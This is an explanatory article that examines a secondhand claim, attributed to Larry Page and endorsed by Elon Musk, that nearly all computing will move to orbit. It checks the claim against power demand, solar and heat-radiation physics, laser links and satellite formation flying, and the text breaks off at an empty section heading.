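# Larry Page's reported prediction that 99.999% of computing will move to space, and Elon Musk's endorsement of it

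## What Page is reported to have said and what Musk endorsed

In November 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, endorsed a prediction that 99.999% of computing will one day take place in space. A podcast host had attributed the prediction to Google co-founder Larry Page. The prediction is based on a proposal for orbital data centers, each made up of one or more satellites whose computer chips do work otherwise done in a data center on Earth. When Musk wrote, Google already had a prototype satellite with four AI chips in orbit. SpaceX had asked US regulators to license a constellation of up to one million computing satellites, called Starmind, and they agreed 17 days later.

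The 99.999% figure became public through the November 4 episode of the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*, in which host Patrick O'Shaughnessy talked with Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026), O'Shaughnessy retold an anecdote in which someone asked Page how much of the world's computing would end up in orbit, and Page answered "five nines". On Sunday, November 8, Musk wrote on X: "Larry Page has made many accurate predictions and this is one of them." *Musk Dukung Prediksi Larry Page, 99,999 Persen Komputasi Dunia Bisa Beroperasi* (Diniar, 2026), an Indonesian newspaper report that relays the financial news site Benzinga, adds that Musk was replying to a clip of the episode and that O'Shaughnessy had only just heard the story when he told it.

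"Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999%, used mostly to describe reliability. A cloud service with five nines of availability is down for a little over five minutes a year. If 99.999% of the world's computing moved to space, one part in 100,000 would stay on the ground. Page, if he said it, may not have meant the number literally. Engineers can also use the phrase to mean "practically all", and he may not have calculated anything before giving a two-word answer to a casual question.

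### How well attested the remark is

The story begins with a conversation, on an unknown date, between Page and a person whom the press accounts do not name. It reached O'Shaughnessy after an unknown number of retellings. O'Shaughnessy told it on a published recording, a clip of the recording was posted on X, and Musk replied to the clip publicly. The record is good from O'Shaughnessy's telling onward, but everything before that depends on the memory of people nobody can question.

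Musk endorsed the forecast in his post but did not claim to have heard Page make it, so the post does not confirm the attribution. The two men were friends for years, and Musk may well know what Page thinks about space, but he could have written the same post after first learning of the remark from the clip. The post also restated a view Musk already held. In September 2026 he commented on a video about Google's satellite project, predicting that computing will move almost entirely off the Earth, according to *ماسك يتوقع انتقال الحوسبة بالكامل إلى الفضاء تزامناً مع اختبارات تجريها غوغل* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. Open Magazine's *AI Data Centres in Space?* (2026) reports that he made the same forecast that week. The post was also the second time in ten days that he had credited Page with foresight about space. In late October he acknowledged that Page might be right about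 exploring the galaxy by 2100 with von Neumann probes, robotic spacecraft that build copies of themselves, according to Fraga's *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026).

The press dropped some of the uncertainty as it repeated the story. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'This Is One of Them'* (2026) credits Page with a "daring vision", though the summary line does call the prediction secondhand. Diniar's opening paragraph states outright that Page predicted the shift, and the podcast anecdote doesn't appear until the third paragraph. The same report also weakens the prediction, from computing that *will* be in space to computing that *could* be. Someone who read only the headline would be too sure about who made the prediction and would think it was weaker than the one attributed to Page.

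EconoTimes was the most careful of these outlets. It noted that nobody had provided or verified a direct statement from Page, and that his exact words, what he meant by "compute" and any timetable remain unverified.

People in the industry use "compute" to mean computing capacity, which they measure by the number of chips, operations per second, or the watts of power that the machines draw. A share of the world's AI chips differs from a share of all processors, which include those in every phone, car and cash register. Page could have meant AI computing alone or all computing.

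The missing date is nearly as serious a problem. A remark made in 2026, with Google's hardware about to fly or already flying, would mean something different from one made over dinner ten years ago. Without a timetable, the prediction also can't be proven wrong, because a low share in 2035 or 2060 is compatible with a high share later. Musk, by contrast, predicted on October 31 that the AI and cloud computing capacity deployed to low Earth orbit in 2029 will far exceed capacity on the ground, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026). His prediction is much bolder than Page's about timing but much weaker about the final share, since orbit's share would be about 91% if it held ten times as much capacity as the ground.

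Neither EconoTimes nor Diniar reports any comment on the story from Page or Google. Google's public statements about computing in orbit concern its research project, Suncatcher, whose next milestone is a 2027 test of two interconnected satellites. That plan is equally consistent with Page believing that nearly all computing will move to space and with Google wanting to find out whether the idea works at all.

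The story is plausible, since Page has a reputation for long-range bets and helped to found a company that is now testing the idea. But plausible anecdotes spread easily even when they are false. The record supports only the claim that by early November 2026 investors were repeating a remark of this kind and attributing it to Page. The remark may be accurate word for word, but it is no reason to treat 99.999% as the result of an analysis by Page or Google, and Musk offered no analysis of his own when he endorsed it.

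### Data centers and the shortage of electricity

A data center is a building that houses racks of computers and the transformers, backup power and cooling equipment that keep them running. E-mail, banking, video and AI services all depend on data centers. Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so an operator needs power to run the chips and more power to cool them.

AI has increased the amount of power that a rack of computers draws. Companies train and run large AI models on many thousands of specialized chips working in parallel, and they pack those chips tightly because data has to move between them quickly. In the summer of 2026, Casado and two colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz presented figures showing that racks drawing 5 to 10 kilowatts are giving way to racks drawing 100 to 150, the Chinese financial journalist 董 reported in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*.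 One of the newer racks uses about as much electricity as a hundred American homes.

The best-known estimates of electricity use by US data centers come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. According to EconoTimes, the laboratory's June 2026 report estimated that data centers could use between 9.5% and 15.3% of US electricity in 2030, depending on the scenario, up from its estimate of 4.4% for 2023. At current US consumption of somewhat over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, the 2030 range equals a continuous draw of about 45 to 70 gigawatts, and more if total consumption grows. The range is wide for a forecast only four years ahead, with the upper scenario 1.6 times the lower one.

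These estimates of demand do not by themselves show that the grid will fail to meet it, and most of the evidence that it will fail comes from people with a commercial interest in the claim. When announcing a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, Casado and his colleagues said that new data centers will need about 44 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while they expected the grid to add only about 25. Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, a company that builds orbital data centers, blamed permitting for the delay. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, he said that permitting alone takes five to ten years for a new 100-megawatt energy project, particularly in North America. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February, Musk named the limited rate at which manufacturers can produce gas and wind turbines as a further bottleneck.

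These accounts describe power infrastructure being built too slowly, rather than the United States running out of energy. A company can buy chips and put up a building faster than a utility can get a power plant and a transmission line approved and built, and at the prices AI companies now pay, years of waiting cost them a great deal. An investor's interest in this conclusion does not make it false, and the laboratory's numbers at least make the pressure on the grid credible.

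### What an orbital data center is

Each satellite would get its power from solar panels instead of a utility. It would carry computer chips to do the work and radiators, which are panels that shed heat as infrared light, since there is no air or water in orbit to carry the heat away. Lasers would link the satellites, and lasers or radio would carry requests and answers to and from the ground.

A satellite's orbit determines how steady its solar power is. In an ordinary low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground), a satellite circles the planet in around an hour and a half and can spend as much as a third of that time in the Earth's shadow, so it needs heavy batteries or must stop working in the dark. Most designs for orbital computing therefore use a dawn-dusk orbit, in which the satellite passes close to both poles and follows the line on the ground between day and night.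 This keeps the Sun to one side of the satellite's path, so the Earth rarely blocks it.

The Earth goes around the Sun once a year, so an orbit whose plane stayed fixed in space would drift away from the day-night line within weeks. But the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of an orbit. For orbits several hundred kilometers up, a tilt of around 98 degrees to the equator makes the plane turn just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which keeps pace with the Sun. Engineers call any such orbit sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the version that stays over the day-night line. A satellite at these heights still crosses the Earth's shadow briefly on each lap for part of the year, around one of the solstices. Its panels are in continuous sunlight for the rest of the year.

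### What Casado argued

Besides electricity, the podcast also covered permission to build. According to Diniar and EconoTimes, Casado cited hundreds of bills that U.S. legislators have proposed to limit data centers. He argued that such obstacles, along with the difficulty of construction itself, could lead operators to consider sites abroad or in space.

Others had made the argument before him. In February 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk described how hard it is to get permits for large solar installations on land, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel concluded, "So space is really a regulatory play." Musk partly agreed, replying that growth is harder on the ground than in orbit. He then said the advantages of constant sunlight will make space by far the cheapest place for AI.

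The regulatory argument gives some companies a good reason to consider orbit, but it is a poor reason to expect 99.999% of computing to move there. Casado himself named the alternative of building in another country, which operators can do today with ordinary equipment. Bills may also fail to pass, and a legislature that restricts data centers can reverse the restrictions when investment goes elsewhere. Satellites need permits too, and Starmind could not go ahead without a license. Even a complete ban on new data centers in the United States would leave the existing ones in place, and for as long as they ran, far more than one part in 100,000 of the world's computing would remain on the ground.

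Moving to orbit would also leave some of the shortages that Casado describes in place. In the summer, he and his colleagues listed shortages of chips, memory, networking, cooling, transformers and even copper mines, and said that suppliers had sold out key components into 2028. Orbit would relieve the need for grid power and building permits, but satellites need the same chips and memory, and they would add demand for rockets, solar panels and radiators. If chips turn out to be the tightest constraint over the next few years, a company that sends them to space will gain less than one would expect from the electricity figures.

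The remark attributed to Page concerns only the share of computing that will move to space. For nearly all of it to move, computing in orbit would have to be possible and become cheaper than computing on Earth, and much else would have to be true. Evidence for one of these three claims, about feasibility, cost and share, is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. Google's prototype bears on whether the hardware works, and Casado's argument bears on cost and delay.

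### Who stands to gain

Musk has the clearest interest in the prediction. SpaceX sells launches, and anyone who wanted to move even a modest part of the world's computing into orbit would have to buy a great many of them or leave the business to SpaceX's own Starmind satellites. SpaceX also began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, as Richmond (2026) reported that day in *Top Venture Capital Investor*. Its share price depends heavily on what people believe about AI. Musk told employees at a staff meeting that summer that AI will make up 99% of the company's value within five years, according to Terzo (2026) in *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value of*.

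Casado also has ties to SpaceX. Richmond describes his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, as one of the company's longtime backers. Casado leads the firm's infrastructure team, which was involved with the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor in a sale that Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, calls the largest exit of its kind ever. These ties have no bearing on whether Casado described the proposed bills correctly, but they do mean that anyone was unlikely to argue the other side in the podcast conversation, from which the whole story comes.

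Google's position is more complicated, because it is an owner, a customer and a prospective rival of SpaceX. In January 2015 SpaceX announced that Google and the fund manager Fidelity had together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company. Later share issues will have diluted that percentage, but SpaceX's value has grown enormously since. Donald Harrison, a Google executive, sat on SpaceX's board until his resignation, which EconoTimes had reported by November 10, 2026. Google's prototype reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket. If Google built a large constellation, it would compete with Starmind while quite possibly paying SpaceX for the launches. As a shareholder, Google would get a little of that money back.

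The same applies, less directly, to Page, who kept a large holding in Google's parent company, Alphabet, after he stopped running it in 2019. If he did say "five nines", he was predicting a future in which his own investments would do well. But people tend to have less reason to promote their shares in private than in public, and such a belief could as easily be a cause of Google's investments as a result of them.

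By far the largest payments between Google and SpaceX are now for computers on Earth. Under a contract of June 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029 to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips and other equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). That is about $30 billion over 33 months, or almost $8,400 per chip per month if the whole price is assigned to the Nvidia chips. In late November, Udinmwen's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (2026) reported that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Google and the AI company Anthropic. A few days later, Musk said that Google would like to rent more. The existing contract, whose chips are all on the ground, runs to the middle of 2029, the year in which Musk expects computing in orbit to be far ahead of computing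 on Earth.

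## What a 99.999% share would require

A 99.999% share means 99,999 units of computing in orbit for every unit on Earth. The world could get there by building an enormous amount in orbit, by shutting down almost everything on the ground, or by some mixture of the two. Each added nine makes the task about ten times larger, so 99% and 99.999%, which sound nearly alike, differ by a factor of about a thousand. With computing measured in watts and a round 100 gigawatts (GW) as the fixed quantity, the numbers are:

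| Share in orbit | Units in orbit per unit on Earth | Orbit's power if Earth keeps 100 GW | Earth's power if orbit has 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| 90% | 9 | 900 GW | 11 GW |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 terawatts (TW) | 1 GW |
| 99.9% | 999 | 100 TW | 100 megawatts (MW) |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 1,000 TW | 10 MW |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | 10,000 TW | 1 MW |

AI data centers will probably reach 100 GW soon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch added up the chips' rated power and multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. This gives the capacity needed at full load, which is more than the chips actually use. Ostrovsky (2026) says in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centers' power needs have been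 doubling roughly every year. At that pace, AI would pass 100 GW in the second half of 2027.

Estimates of how much electricity all data centers use vary widely. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and expects 950 terawatt-hours, or 108 GW, in 2030. The Energy Institute, a professional body, counts 788 terawatt-hours, or 90 GW, for 2025, as Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. The gap hardly matters here, because a base twice as large adds only one doubling to the about 17 already needed.

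### If computing on Earth stays as it is

Starmind's full million satellites, at an assumed 100 kilowatts each, would supply 100 GW. If computing on the ground also used 100 GW, orbit's share would be 50%. Raising that share to 99.999% with the same amount on the ground would require 10,000 TW in orbit, or 100 billion satellites of that size.

World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.6 TW, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported by Switchgear Magazine. The computers in orbit would draw about 10,000 TW, or about 2,750 times as much. The world installed a record 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, two months of installations would match Starmind's 100 GW in rated power, but reaching 10,000 TW would take more than 10,000 years.

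Delivering 10,000 TW would take about 24.5 million square kilometers of solar panels, about the area of North America, if the panels turned 30% of sunlight into electricity. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, according to NASA Earth Observatory, so each square meter of panel would yield about 408 watts. The panels would have to catch about 33,000 TW of sunlight, about a fifth of the 175,000 TW that the Earth intercepts, according to BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*.

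In theory, low orbit has room for that area of panels. Seen from the Sun, satellites in dawn-dusk orbits form a ring just outside the Earth's edge. Between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, the ring covers about 72 million square kilometers, and the panels would fill a third of it. Each 100-kilowatt satellite would carry about 245 square meters of panels, and the centers of neighboring satellites would be about 27 meters apart. Any other satellite or piece of debris at those heights would cross the ring twice per orbit, with about a one-in-three chance of hitting a panel each time, so it would probably hit one within a few hours.

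Operators could instead spread the satellites over all low orbits. At a height of 1,000 kilometers, about a quarter of them would be in the Earth's shadow at any moment, so operators would need more panels. Another quarter would be between the Earth and the Sun, where they would block around 6% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. In practice, low orbit could not hold 10,000 TW of computing. The remark attributed to Page was about space in general, and higher orbits have far more room, but signals from there would take longer to reach users.

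One part of this arithmetic favors the prediction. If computing grew to 10,000 TW, it would produce too much heat to stay on the ground. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, according to BioNumbers, and another 10,000 TW would raise the heat it has to shed by 8%. That would warm the planet by around five degrees Celsius, before counting further effects such as melting ice. Someone who expects demand for computing to keep growing for a very long time therefore has a good reason to expect most of it to end up off the Earth. But nobody has shown that the world will want thousands of times more power for computing than it now uses for everything.

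### If computing on Earth shrinks

With Starmind's 100 GW in orbit, a 99.999% share would leave about 1 MW for all computing on Earth, enough for seven to ten of the dense racks that AI companies now install. Ostrovsky writes that the first phase of a single Meta data center, due in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, or 1,700 times that amount. Even if that first phase were the only data center capacity left on Earth, orbit would need 170 TW to hold a 99.999% share, which is 47 times the world's electricity supply.

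A company that has already paid for a data center and its chips saves only the running costs by switching them off, so it will keep them on as long as they earn more than that. Cheaper computing in orbit would therefore stop new construction on the ground long before it emptied existing data centers. Some customers would still pay extra to compute on Earth, such as those who need very fast responses or governments that want their data kept at home. A 99.999% share in space would limit all computing on Earth, including theirs, to one part in 100,000 of the total.

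### How long the growth would take

Going from 50% to 99.999% takes 16.6 doublings of computing in orbit if computing on the ground stays constant. The time this takes depends on the growth rate, and nobody has a long enough record of orbital computing growth to extrapolate from. Growth rates in related industries suggest a range. The fastest is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, where Juniewicz and You found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024.

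| If orbital computing grew as fast as | Growth per year | Years from 50% to 99.999% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 times | 12.5 |
| Power needs of AI data centers (Ostrovsky) | 2 times | 17 |
| World solar generation over the past ten years (Fulghum and colleagues) | 27% | 48 |
| Electricity use of AI data centers, projected for 2025–2030 (IEA) | 25% | 52 |
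| Electricity use of all data centers in 2025 (IEA) | 17% | 73 |
| World electricity demand in 2025 (Fulghum and colleagues) | 2.8% | about 420 |

The 12.5 years in the top row are a best case. Epoch's rate describes new sales, which can grow faster than the total number of chips in use, and it has already fallen from about sixfold growth in 2023. It also measures computing power rather than the electricity satellites would need. Solar generation may be a better guide, because orbital computing would run on solar panels. Fulghum and colleagues call solar the fastest-growing electricity source of all time, but even at solar's pace, the same growth would take about half a century.

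All these times assume that computing on the ground doesn't grow. Each time it doubles, computing in orbit must double once more to reach the same share, and AI data center capacity is now doubling about once a year. If computing on the ground grew at that rate for five years, a 99.999% share would require 320,000 TW in orbit, nearly twice the sunlight that the Earth intercepts.

Orbital computing must also first reach a 50% share. If the four chips on Google's prototype together draw about a kilowatt, reaching 100 GW would take 27 doublings. The early doublings are easier than the later ones because a single rocket full of computing satellites would achieve several at once.

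### Which computing counts

The arithmetic changes little if the figure refers to all data centers rather than AI alone. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use more power than all conventional data center hardware combined by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). All data center hardware would then use less than twice as much power as AI servers alone.

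The answer is very different if Page meant all computing and meant the number literally, because phones, cars and pacemakers have to carry their processors with them. If five billion phones have processors that average a tenth of a watt, a deliberately low guess, together they draw half a gigawatt. Computing in orbit would then have to draw 50 TW to reach 99.999% against the phones alone, about 14 times the world's electricity supply. People would also need chips on the ground to send requests to the satellites and display the answers.

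The power required also depends on how computing is measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts operations per second, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit, so a new chip counts for more than an old one that draws the same power. Hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued for 12.5 years, new chips would do nearly 70 times as much work per watt. An orbital fleet of new chips could then reach a 99.999% share against 100 GW of today's chips with about 150 TW instead of 10,000 TW, and its panels would cover an area about the size of Germany. This assumes that operators on the ground keep running today's chips for all that time. If they replaced theirs too, the requirement would go back to 10,000 TW.

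The prediction would be easiest to meet if it covered only new capacity. If companies added 100 GW in orbit in some year and 1 MW on the ground, 99.999% of that year's new computing would be in space, whatever was already running on Earth. Musk's forecast for 2029 may be of this kind, since it concerns capacity deployed in that year. Orbit's share of all computing would rise more slowly. If the world's total kept growing 2.5 times a year and every new chip went to orbit, orbit would have 60% of the total after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. Each further tenfold cut in the ground's share would take about another two and a half years, or less if operators retired the old chips on the ground.

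### What the literal and loose readings commit their holders to

In September, Musk forecast that computing in space "will obviously round up to 100% of all compute", as quoted by Open Magazine. This is a looser claim than the "five nines" he endorsed in November. Any share from 99.5% upward rounds to 100%, and 99.5% requires 199 units of computing in orbit for each one on Earth. With 100 GW on the ground, that comes to about 20 TW in orbit. Five nines requires about 500 times as much. Nothing suggests that Musk changed his mind between the two statements, and he probably treats them as the same claim, which is a good reason to read the November endorsement loosely.

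For the prediction to be literally true, either computing in orbit must grow to use thousands of times the world's present electricity supply, or companies and governments must abandon practically every data center on Earth. A mixture of the two would make each part easier. If computing on the ground shrank to 1 GW, orbit would need 100 TW, which is still nearly 30 times the world's electricity supply, and most of today's AI data centers would have to close. Even a large cost advantage for orbit would not establish the prediction, because a few small uses that stay on the ground for other reasons would bring the share below 99.999%.

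"Nearly all, eventually" is a much more modest claim. At 99%, Earth could keep 100 GW of data centers, more than three times what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need. Orbit would need 9.9 TW, about 2.7 times the world's electricity supply, from panels covering roughly the area of Sardinia. This is still an extraordinary forecast, because orbit would have to become the cheaper place for most work and total demand would have to grow to about a hundred times what stays on the ground. But profitable data centers on Earth could stay open. Someone who holds this view could make it testable by naming a year by which orbit will account for, say, half of new AI capacity, since that has to happen before orbit can reach 99% of the total.

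## Physical calculations: sunlight, heat and communication

When Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, it concluded that fundamental physics does not rule out computing in space, according to Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot*. It named heat, fast communication with the ground and reliability as problems still to solve. A 100-kilowatt satellite is a convenient size for checking that conclusion, because it could power about one rack of current AI chips.

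### Sunlight

In full sunlight of 1,361 watts per square meter, panels that are 30% efficient yield about 408 watts per square meter. The satellite therefore needs 100,000 ÷ 408, or about 245 square meters of panel, slightly less than the area of a tennis court.

A working satellite would need a larger panel area. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates 5,640 square meters for a satellite that delivers 1 megawatt to its computers, which scales down to 564 for 100 kilowatts. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for losses in the power electronics, the electricity that pumps and transmitters use, and the loss of panel output with age. Google's estimate for the panels on SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini internet satellites is in between, at about 270 watts per square meter, or 370 square meters for 100 kilowatts. It assumes that the cells are 22% efficient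 and cover 90% of the panel.

In Google's Suncatcher preprint, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) write that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy per year as a panel at mid-latitude on Earth. The orbiting panel receives 1,361 watts per square meter almost all the time. An eighth of that is about 170 watts per square meter, a plausible year-round average for a fixed panel in northern Italy, for example, after allowing for nights, clouds and the low winter sun.

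A panel in a sunny desert receives an average of about 270 watts of sunlight per square meter, which reduces the advantage of orbit to five times. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses this figure. The advantage over northern Italy can also fall to about five times if the satellite flies in an ordinary low orbit instead of a dawn-dusk orbit, because it then spends time in the Earth's shadow.

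The claim compares solar panels in space with solar panels on the ground. An operator on the ground could collect the same energy over a year with about 2,000 square meters of panels, but would also need batteries for the night. The comparison doesn't apply to a data center that buys its electricity from gas or nuclear plants.

### Heat

The vacuum around a satellite holds heat in, as a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot, so the radiators have to shed practically all of the 100 kilowatts as infrared light. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) counts this among the limits that engineers can manage but not remove. Because space is cold, people often still count cooling as an advantage. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (2026), for example, lists it among the potential benefits of moving computers to orbit.

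The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates. Its theoretical maximum is 1, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

At 300 K (27 °C), each side of such a radiator sheds about 413 watts per square meter. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds 827 watts per square meter, so it needs an area of 121 square meters to shed 100 kilowatts. At 340 K (67 °C) it needs only 73 square meters, because the heat radiated rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature.

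| Radiator temperature | Panel area if it faces only cold space | Panel area including heat from the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 121 m² | 138 m² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 93 m² | 104 m² |
| 340 K (67 °C) | 73 m² | 79 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 52 m² | 55 m² |

The last column is for a vertical panel 650 kilometers above the Earth, edge-on to the Sun. Each side absorbs about 50 watts per square meter of the infrared light that the Earth emits. Sunlight that hits the panel, directly or after reflecting off the Earth, adds to this. Turyshev calculates that a radiator needs 25% more area if it absorbs heat equal to 20% of its output, and 67% more if it absorbs 40%.

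Published designs give areas of the same order. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites an estimate that 4 square meters of two-sided panel at 45 °C can shed 4 kilowatts. At that rate, the 100-kilowatt satellite would need 100 square meters. Turyshev's base case needs 2,500 square meters for 1 megawatt. If that counts every radiating surface, as his formula suggests, the 100-kilowatt satellite would need 125 square meters of two-sided panel. The radiator would therefore be smaller than the solar panels and, although large for a spacecraft, physically possible.

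A hotter radiator would be smaller still, but the chips limit how hot it can get. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, and the temperature drops a little at every joint between them. In January 2026 Musk wrote that AI chips are designed to run at 370 K. If the drops total 30 degrees, a chip at 370 K needs a radiator at 340 K. Turyshev writes that processors generally have to run well below the temperature that would damage them to stay efficient and last long.

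Google plans to use heat pipes to carry heat from the chips to the radiator. A heat pipe is a sealed metal tube that contains a little liquid and a porous lining called a wick. At the hot end, the liquid boils and absorbs heat. The vapor flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases the heat into the radiator. The wick then draws the liquid back, as a paper towel soaks up water, so the pipe needs no pump or other moving parts that could fail.

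To move more heat, or to move it farther, engineers pump a liquid around a loop. If the liquid is water and it warms by 10 °C, carrying 100 kilowatts takes about 2.4 kilograms of water per second. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a small version, in which water runs through thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins. Each radiator measures about 2 by 3 meters, weighs about 5 kilograms and sheds about 2 kilowatts while the electronics stay at about 80 °C. The 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 50 of them. Small meteoroids can puncture the tubes, so a large radiator needs valves that close off a damaged part.

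Richard Campbell, a software podcaster who has criticized orbital data centers, thinks cooling them is solvable but requires heavy equipment. In Bronsdon's interview *Elon's Space Data Centers Don't Add Up. Space Power Does* (2026), he estimates that the radiators weigh two to three times as much as the solar panels. Turyshev's ranges for current technology put the two weights closer together, at roughly 0.5 to 2.5 metric tons of radiator and 0.6 to 3.3 metric tons of solar panel for 100 kilowatts. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), Van Berkel, a critic of orbital training, finds it plausible to cool 100 kilowatts without pumps, but he assumes a radiator at 370 K and ignores absorbed heat.

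No company has yet run 100 kilowatts of chips in orbit. Google's prototype runs its four chips for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

### Why Google's satellites would fly so close together

One common way to train a large AI model is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the training text. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The next step cannot begin until this exchange is over, so chips are idle while they wait for data.

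On the ground, each of Google's chips exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbors. A commercial laser link between satellites carries between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want each link to carry about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second, and propose to achieve this by shortening the distance between satellites.

A laser beam spreads as it travels. A beam from a telescope 10 centimeters wide has a radius of at least 95 meters after 5,000 kilometers, so a receiver of the same size catches at best 1.6 microwatts of the 5 watts sent. Over long distances, the received power falls with the square of the distance. Data centers use equipment that sends 24 colors of light through one fiber, each carrying its own data. Between satellites, this equipment would transmit 9.6 terabits per second, but it needs to receive about 240 microwatts,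 or 150 times what arrives at 5,000 kilometers, so the satellites would have to be about 12 times closer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the maximum distance at about 300 kilometers.

Received power alone therefore doesn't require staying within a kilometer. But at about 5 kilometers, a beam can arrive as narrow as it left the telescope, and shorter distances allow narrower beams, so engineers can replace the single beam with several side by side. Four fit into the same 10-centimeter opening at 1.25 kilometers and sixteen at 320 meters, and each carries its own 24 colors. The shorter distance also reduces the delay.

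This explains why Campbell's account differs from Google's design. Campbell says that Suncatcher keeps its satellites within about a hundred kilometers of each other, which is roughly the distance at which fast links become possible. Google describes a much tighter cluster, with 81 satellites inside a circle of 1 kilometer radius and neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In laboratory tests, Google has so far sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, about a twelfth of its target.

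### How the formation holds together

The satellites could stay together without constantly firing thrusters. In Google's design, all 81 have the same orbital period but follow slightly different, slightly elliptical orbits at a mean height of 650 kilometers. Each satellite dips below the center of the cluster and pulls ahead, then rises above it and falls behind. Seen from the center, it completes an ellipse twice as long as it is high on each lap of the Earth. The whole cluster fits into a moving ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer high.

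The Earth's equatorial bulge disturbs this pattern. Changing the proportions of the ellipse from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 cancels most of the effect. According to the preprint, the remaining drift is less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, which thrusters can correct with little propellant.

Operators might save some of the propellant by tilting the satellites so that the thin air and the pressure of sunlight push some harder than others. *Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters* (2026) analyzes this method for a cluster like Google's. Air drag slows a satellite flying broadside by 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ meters per second squared, which would add up to about 27 meters per second over a year, or nine times the drift at one kilometer. But a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit that points its panels at the Sun flies almost edge-on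 through the air. To increase drag, it has to turn the panels away from the Sun, which reduces its power.

Google chose its arrangement of 81 satellites partly because it is easy to describe. Pénot and Balakrishnan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fit 367 satellites into the same space with the same minimum distance of 100 meters. They tilt the plane of the cluster by 60 degrees, so that the satellites move in circles instead of ellipses and the cluster rotates like a solid wheel. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, Google's cluster would have about 8 megawatts and the larger one about 37. Van Berkel writes that the largest training runs draw tens of megawatts and that their power use grows 2.2 times a year, so even the larger cluster might soon be too small for such a run.

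Campbell also doubts that there is room for SpaceX's planned million satellites, since he estimates that about 4,300 fit into one orbital shell at 500 kilometers if they stay 10 kilometers apart. But an orbit at that height is about 43,000 kilometers around, so 4,300 satellites would fill only one orbit, and a shell contains many. The objection is stronger for dawn-dusk orbits, which all lie in nearly the same plane, but each 10-kilometer slot could hold a whole cluster instead of one satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band in low orbit to have room for terawatts of computing. If the ground kept 100 gigawatts, that might be enough for a 99% share in space, but it would be far too little for 99.999%.

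### Whether satellites could train a large model

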